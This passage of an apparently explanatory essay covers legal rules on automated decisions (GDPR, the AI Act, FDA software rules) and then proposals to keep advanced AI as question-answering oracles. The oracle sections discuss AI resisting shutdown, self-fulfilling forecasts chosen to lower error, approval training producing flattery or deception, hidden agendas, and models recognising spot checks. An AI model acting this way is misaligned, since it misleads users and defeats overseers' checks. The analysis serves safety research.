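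The label matters because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. German law regulated the *use* of credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough to authorise their production. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU returned the case to Wiesbaden to settle whether the German exemption applied.

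A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), dealt with the explanation a person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

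The CJEU suggested that the company could tell the customer how much her result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This reverses the test of effective authority, because it changes the facts and keeps the scoring method fixed. The customer would learn why she got a low score, but not whether the phone company would have accepted her if her score had not been low.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording, under which a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned a prohibition with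 limited exceptions.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have been sympathetic. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed that a Council draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. In May, another Council draft (Council of the EU, 2026) again described the article as a right not to be subject to such decisions. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations will start only after the European Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The old Article 22 was therefore still in force in late October 2026.

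Even the Commission's version would leave "decision" undefined. The broad reading in SCHUFA could therefore survive, but companies could find it easier to justify the decisions it covers.

### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems before anyone uses them, so it can't depend entirely on what users later do. An annex lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Systems for these uses normally count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

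Article 6(3) of the Act, in its 2024 text, exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system is intended for any one of four purposes. The examples below come from the Act's preamble.

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
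- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the language of a drafted document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

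Lawyers can read the general test and the four purposes together in two ways. On the generous reading, a system with one of these purposes is exempt, because the legislature has already judged such systems harmless. On the stricter reading, the provider must also show that the particular system doesn't materially influence the outcome. A search tool that reliably omits one kind of document would be exempt on the generous reading but might not be on the stricter one. The preamble supports giving some weight to influence, since it describes an exempt system as one with no impact on the substance of the decision.

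This dispute matters less because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is preparatory. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Software that scores job applicants for a shortlist therefore can't qualify for the exemption, though software that only converts their CVs to a common format might.

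The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the national authority on request. But the provider has a financial interest in the answer and makes its assessment before seeing how customers use the system. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline.

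Providers also have more time to comply. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the Council adopted the Omnibus amending the AI Act on 29 June 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety rules.

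### Medical software that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern from a device that records signals.
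- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

Under the law, software can recommend a treatment without being regulated as a device, provided the clinician can see why it made the recommendation. But a program that only measures a tumour on a scan is a device, even though it recommends nothing. The law is stricter about software that analyses scans and signals partly because a clinician can't easily repeat the analysis by reading through it.

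In 2022 guidance on how it would apply these conditions, the FDA interpreted "recommendations" narrowly. It treated software as a device if it gave one specific output instead of a list of options, or if it supported an urgent decision. It cited automation bias as a reason, saying that people are more likely to defer to software when it gives a single answer or when they have little time. The National Research Council panel had worried about single suggestions in air traffic control for much the same reason.

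The FDA relaxed this in a January 2026 revision, saying that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change makes some sense, because if every competent doctor would give the same drug, listing two inferior ones does not make a doctor's choice freer. However, the software's maker has to judge in advance that only one option is appropriate, and that judgement may be wrong for an unusual patient.

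To make review possible, the 2022 guidance recommended describing the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it, its validation results and any missing patient information. These details help clinicians who want to check, but the legal condition depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends, not on how often clinicians check. People may not check even when they can. The pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire warning, for example, could have checked other indicators.

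### A tool that sorts referrals for a nurse

The three rules can give different answers about one system. Suppose a hospital clinic receives 200 letters each Monday from family doctors asking it to see their patients. A tool reads each letter and estimates how urgent the case is. A nurse then reads up to 40 letters a day, starting with those the tool rated most urgent, and books the appointments. She doesn't reach the 190th letter until Friday. Even if she sees at once that the tool underestimated its urgency, the patient has lost four days.

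The table compares three ways of using software in this clinic. The answers are judgements about how the rules would probably apply, since no court or regulator has ruled on the example.

| Arrangement | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 6(3) of the AI Act | FDA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool sends each letter to the right department, without rating urgency | Probably not a decision | Exempt as a procedural task, if the use is on the list at all | Probably administrative software, not a device |
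| The tool rates urgency, and the nurse reads all 200 letters the same day | Probably not a decision, unless she nearly always follows the rating | No exemption, because the tool profiles patients | Not a device if she can review the reasons |
| The tool rates urgency, and the nurse reads 40 letters a day in that order | Possibly a decision, if the delay could seriously harm a patient | No exemption, because the tool profiles patients | Same as above, unless the maker intends it for urgent decisions |

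The last two arrangements use identical software and differ only in how many nurses the clinic employs. They probably have the same status under the AI Act and the FDA rules. Only Article 22, as the CJEU interprets it, might treat them differently, because in the last arrangement the order determines how long a patient waits.

It is uncertain whether SCHUFA would extend this far. The CJEU referred to a three-party situation in which the agency held information the bank lacked. Here the hospital runs the tool and books the appointments, so it cannot blame another organisation and could demand an explanation from its supplier. The hospital could argue that the gap in protection does not exist here. The patient could reply that the broad meaning of "decision" did not depend on that gap, and that a ranking which fixes her waiting time plays a determining role.

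If she won, the hospital would need her explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, along with safeguards, because Article 22 sets stricter limits on automated decisions that use health data. The hospital could avoid this by having a nurse skim every letter on Monday before the tool's order takes effect, which would take staff time but would also protect the patient.

Under the AI Act, whether the tool is high-risk depends first on which patients it sorts. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but sorting patients for an ordinary outpatient clinic may not be. The tool could also be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. Article 6(3), which exempts some preparatory tools, would not exempt it on that ground because the article applies only to the listed uses. A supplier could therefore be right that its tool only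 prepares the nurse's decision and still have to meet all the high-risk duties.

Whether the FDA treats the tool as a device depends on what the letters contain. If the tool reads only text, it could qualify for the exemption. If a family doctor attaches a photograph of a mole and the tool analyses that medical image, it becomes a device, although the nurse's task is unchanged. The condition that the nurse can review the tool's reasons also works better for letters at the top of the list. By Monday evening she may have checked the reasons for 40 ratings, but she won't open the 190th letter until Friday, even though the reasons for its rating are available too.

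### Rules based on place and rules based on influence

Article 6(3) classifies a system mainly by its place in the process. A supplier can therefore learn its duties before it starts selling, without tracking how each customer uses the system. This approach also keeps ordinary tools out of the strictest rules. A search box in a hospital's records system can change a prescription by finding an old allergy, and so can a translation program or a spelling checker that corrects the name of a drug. If any effect on a decision were enough to trigger those rules, the suppliers of all these tools would need risk management systems and technical files. Some small suppliers would stop selling them, and hospitals might go back to searching records by hand and miss more allergies.

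SCHUFA comes closer to a rule based on influence, which companies can't escape by redrawing an organisation chart or changing who signs off. That matters because the experiments described earlier found large effects from displays that left people free to choose. But an influence test can be hard to apply properly. If a tool raised the share of cases marked urgent from 25% to 30%, a randomised study would need about 1,250 cases with the tool and 1,250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A credit agency could manage that, but it would be slow for a clinic with only a few hundred patients who have the relevant disease.

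The FDA's condition depends on whether a professional could reach her own conclusion from the same material, rather than on place or measured influence. This is a good safeguard against unexplained recommendations, and a maker can build it in before anyone uses the software. It gives less protection against selection, because the nurse can't review something she hasn't reached.

Legislators could combine these approaches. They could use a system's place in the decision process to decide which suppliers must do paperwork before a sale, and require organisations that use the more sensitive systems to check their influence afterwards. A small check can sometimes be enough. Each Monday, the clinic could take ten letters at random from the bottom half of the tool's list and put them, unmarked, among the first 40. The nurse has to read them that week anyway, so her total reading time stays the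 same. But the ten letters pushed out of Monday's batch would push others out of Tuesday's, and so on through the week, so about 32 other patients would wait a day longer. After 50 weeks she would have read 500 low-rated letters early. If she marked 10 of them urgent, the clinic could estimate that about 2% of the patients in the bottom half, or two a week, were waiting longer than they should.

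## Proposals to confine advanced AI to answering questions

Some researchers have proposed that AI that knows far more than its users should only answer questions, leaving every action to people. They hope this would stop an AI from resisting shutdown or seizing resources in pursuit of a goal nobody intended to give it. But people would still rely on its answers when deciding how to act, so the safety of these proposals depends on what shapes those answers.

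### Tools, oracles and the Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. In the definitions quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some chosen measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* repeats his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes better than he can but leaves the driving to him.

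Karnofsky's tool names a best action as well as providing information, so it can reach level 4 on the scale of automation levels, which is in the decision stage. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that has to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A person can easily reject the first. It would be much harder to reject a bad plan with a million steps, because the person would have to rely on the tool's summary.

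In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Unlike the software Karnofsky pictured, which had no aims of its own, an oracle might have goals, so they considered how to contain it and control its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that an oracle could give enormous power to whoever controls it, because the design doesn't prevent its owner from asking harmful questions.

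*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain its data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The system has no goals and keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. It has little freedom in what to say because it is supposed to output only the best estimate of a probability. People choose the questions, carry out the experiments it suggests and decide how much risk to accept.

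One planned use of the Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other AI systems, goes beyond answering questions. It would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. People would set the threshold but might not review each blocked action.

### A prosecutor who never lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed that a person who controls information can steer a perfectly rational listener without telling her anything false. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

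The prosecutor can choose any test, and the judge will know how it works. A perfect test would convict 30 defendants out of 100. He can get more convictions from a worse test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and also 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. The probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is then

30 / (30 + 70 × 3/7) = 30/60 = 50%.

This just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent.

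The prosecutor can get at most 60 convictions, because there are 30 guilty defendants and at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty. If the test flagged 31 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, the probability of guilt would fall to 30/61, or 49.2%, and the judge would convict nobody.

The judge gets 70 verdicts right and 30 wrong, the same as if she acquitted everyone, so the test does not make her verdicts more accurate. Its result is true every time, but it leads to twice as many convictions as a perfect test would. Publishing its error rate would not protect her, because she already knows it. The prosecutor chose the test so that she could not tell the 30 guilty people in the flagged group from the 30 innocent ones.

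A judge who requires stronger proof is harder to influence. The table shows the prosecutor's best test for different standards of proof, again for 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty.

| Probability of guilt the judge requires | Innocent people convicted | Total convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 60% | 20 | 50 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | About 3 | About 33 |

The result depends on the prosecutor and the judge having different goals. If the prosecutor wanted correct verdicts, he would choose the perfect test. He must also be able to commit in advance to a test and to reporting whatever it shows. If he could alter results afterwards, he would report a flag for every defendant. The judge would expect this, ignore the flags and acquit everyone.

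Human advocates often struggle to bind themselves in this way. Software can do it more easily, because a filter can apply one published rule to every case. The assumption of commitment may therefore fit an AI adviser better than it fits a lawyer, which makes the assumption about goals more important.

### An adviser with no stake in the verdict

The core of Bengio's reply to the worry about steering is that an adviser with no preference between conviction and acquittal has no reason to design a test that mixes guilty and innocent people. In the 2025 design, every consistent question has one correct answer, which follows from the AI's data and starting assumptions. If the judge asks about one defendant, the AI should report that person's probability of guilt, and adjusting the number to secure a conviction would make the answer wrong.

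The probability of an event given something impossible is undefined, so training cannot penalise any answer to a question with contradictory premises. Bengio and colleagues wanted to screen out such questions because an AI that could give any answer without penalty might choose one for its effect on the world.

The latest proposal comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. One of the two main requirements in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is that the training data must distinguish facts from people's claims. If the Flat Earth Society states on its website that the Earth accelerates upwards, the data record only that the society said so, and the AI has to work out whether it is true. The aim is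 an AI that explains human writing without imitating the motives behind it.

The other requirement, "consequence invariance", is that training never rewards the AI for what happens after people read its answers. The AI may learn to predict that an answer would start a panic, but its training doesn't favour causing or preventing one.

The 2026 paper also contains a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

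P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The researchers group randomly generated predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Nobody has measured R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind require many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is modest because training gives no direct reward for such a pattern. The assumption about C is more doubtful. Planning helps networks predict, so training might still favour networks that plan, and some of those could have goals of their own. In the 2025 paper, Bengio's team answered a related worry by arguing that a theory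 with a hidden agenda needs extra instructions, and that ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable at the outset. The 2026 team concedes that a network might still contain knowledge it cannot express in words, where an agenda would be harder to find.

The theory also describes a system that does not exist yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the data labelling must achieve but gives no complete method for doing it. Bengio's team wants to train the full system from scratch, because a model that first learned to imitate human text could keep some human drives. In the short term, the team plans to adapt an existing model into a guardrail, which would lack the protection of training from scratch.

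Even with a perfect Scientist AI, the prosecutor could still steer the judge. He could ask the AI about all 100 defendants, learn almost exactly who was guilty, and give the judge only a list of 60 names chosen by his own rule. The AI would have no goal and would have told no lies. The paper's guarantee does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor.

The AI's answer also depends on the facts that someone includes in the question. Suppose a hospital program asks how likely a patient is to tolerate penicillin and attaches the last five years of her record. The honest answer might be 98%, but it might fall to 60% if the program also attached a record of her reaction to the drug seven years ago. Gaps in the training data can have the same effect. An AI trained on an archive that kept the prosecution's papers but lost half of the defence's would overestimate guilt, even if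 it had no preferences.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Some predictions affect the event they describe. Suppose a trusted AI forecasts the chance that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 20%, savers leave their money in the bank and the chance of failure is 5%. If it is 20% or more, they rush to withdraw and the chance rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would therefore both be correct.

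An oracle that learns from the accuracy of its published forecasts would have an incentive to publish the 99% forecast rather than the 5% one, even if accuracy were its only aim. If an event has probability p and the forecast is also p, the average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 99%. Setting off a panic that destroys the bank would cut the oracle's average error by almost four-fifths, because the outcome of a panic is easier to predict than that of an ordinary year.

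In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed two designs that remove this incentive. Their "counterfactual oracle" gets a reward only when nobody sees its answer. For example, a random device might hide one forecast in a hundred, which is later scored against what happened. Savers can't react to a hidden forecast, so the bank's chance of failure stays at 5% and the oracle scores best by forecasting 5%.

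The drawback of such an oracle is that it predicts only what would happen if nobody read its answer. Suppose it forecasts 10,000 deaths in an epidemic, officials respond by closing the schools, and 2,000 people die. The forecast was useful, but it did not cover what would happen once the officials acted on it.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", picks from a short list of answers that people have written, so it can't compose a persuasive essay. A choice from eight answers carries at most three bits of information. But an output this small can still cause harm. The prosecutor's flag carries at most one bit per defendant, and it leads the judge to convict 30 innocent people.

 

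Short answers limit how much an AI can say but do not make it neutral. The low-bandwidth design also depends on rewarding the AI soon after each answer, so that it gains nothing from later events.

Bengio and colleagues adopted a similar idea in 2025. Users could ask what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence, and a second copy of the AI would check whether releasing the answer might cause harm. The 2026 version treats publication as an event whose effects the AI can predict. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

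Almost anyone would write a rule that selects the 5% forecast for the bank. An election is harder because, if forecasting either candidate's victory would cause it, the rule determines who wins. The system could withhold its forecast instead, but people may learn what a missing forecast means. If it publishes forecasts for every healthy bank and none for a fragile one, savers will know which bank to leave.

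### Pressure to please users and to act

Most current AI systems learn partly from people's approval. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that this can produce anything from harmless flattery to deception. Suppose someone asks whether her planned café will survive, and the honest estimate is a 20% chance. If the people who rate answers prefer an encouraging reply 60% of the time, training will push the AI towards encouragement, even though no designer chose that goal.

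Consequence invariance forbids such training. It also forbids a developer from choosing between versions of the predictor based on their effects after release, so a company could not keep a version because it made customers most likely to renew. Following this rule would be costly in a competitive market. The developer could still record what happened after release and include it in later training data, but only as facts for the AI to explain.

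Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers from tools towards agents. A tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, so a business that lets an agent act will often be faster and cheaper. He also expects agents to answer questions better, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to look something up. On this view, forbidding all action makes an AI somewhat less accurate as well as slower.

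The first part of the argument fits what companies have done. Bengio's team wrote in 2025 that the leading developers were increasingly focused on agents. The second part is less decisive, because a person or a simple program can take some of the actions that the AI can't. In Bengio's plan for research, the AI proposes the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people carry them out. This is slower, but a person can review each proposal before running the experiment.

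The separation between answering questions and acting is also easy to undo. A user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do next to reach some goal and have a program carry out each answer. The combined system would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI itself had not changed. Bengio's team acknowledges this and proposes guardrails, along with laws and treaties, since no technical design can stop every user from doing it.

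### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse an honest answer by accident. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of an illness, or odds of 1 to 4. A blood result that is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. An AI reads the same result and tells her that the evidence favours illness by four to one. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 16 to 4, or 80%, when the right answer is still 50%.

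Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a model of this mistake. They describe the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose the doctor's background knowledge and her own evidence each have a precision of 1. Her average squared error without the AI is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the AI's evidence has precision a and she treats it all as new, her error becomes

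1/(2 + a) + 2λa/(2 + a)².

The first term is the error she would have if nothing overlapped, and the second is the error the overlap adds. The table uses an overlap of two-thirds.

| Precision of the AI | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 |

The weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse, the middling one helps her, and the strong one would do better without her. If the overlap λ is below one-half, even a weak AI helps. Above one-half, an AI helps only if its precision exceeds a threshold, which is 2(2λ − 1) with these values.

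A weak AI does modest harm in this model, raising the doctor's error by at most an eighth even if the overlap is complete. The prediction that a strong AI should eventually work alone also depends on the doctor never learning to allow for the overlap, because a doctor who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI. The model is theoretical and offers no new experimental data, though Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances.

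Removing the AI's goals would not prevent double counting, because the doctor makes the mistake. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new evidence from shared evidence. A screen could show the doctor that the AI's estimate is based on the blood result she has already seen and an old record she hasn't.

### Rival advisers and independent sources

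Courts already counter a one-sided prosecutor with a defence lawyer. Suppose the defence can also run any test and must report the result. The judge is about to convict the 60 flagged defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. The defence proves that one of them is guilty. The probability of guilt among the other 59 falls to 29/59, or 49.2%, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor responds by proving that one of the 59 is innocent, which raises the probability for the remaining 58 back to 50%. Each side keeps finding another fact worth revealing until the judge knows who is guilty.

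Opposing lawyers in a courtroom leave the judge well informed, even though neither has that goal. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed something similar for AI, in which two systems debate a question before a human judge. The courtroom example assumes that both sides can test any claim and that the judge can follow every result. If one side is far more capable, or the dispute is about events decades away, the weaker side may have no way to test its opponent's claims.

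Rival systems must also have conflicting interests in the outcome. Two competing companies may both benefit when a customer buys new headphones, so neither has a reason to make its shopping assistant suggest that she keep her old ones.

Independent sources are valuable because they make separate mistakes. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A person flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, but a person flagged independently by both has an 83.1% chance. If the second source merely repeats the first, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who assumes the two are independent will be badly overconfident.

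A second Scientist AI would be a poor check on the first if both had the same data, because the design aims for one correct answer to each question. Two good copies should agree even when a gap in the data has misled them both. Bostrom suggested comparing several oracles with slightly different code and information, but this would help only to the extent that the differences affect what caused the error. *AI Safety* (2026) presents the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

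Spot checks can help verify an AI adviser's answers, but an adviser with hidden goals might recognise them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Checks would be harder to anticipate if they used real cases chosen after the AI had answered.

The judge's best protection is the power to order a test of her own. If she can investigate all 60 flagged defendants thoroughly, she will free the 30 innocent ones and get every verdict right. The prosecutor's test then helps her, because it has already cleared 40 people. If she has time to investigate only 10 of the 60, she can expect to free about five innocent people and convict about 25.
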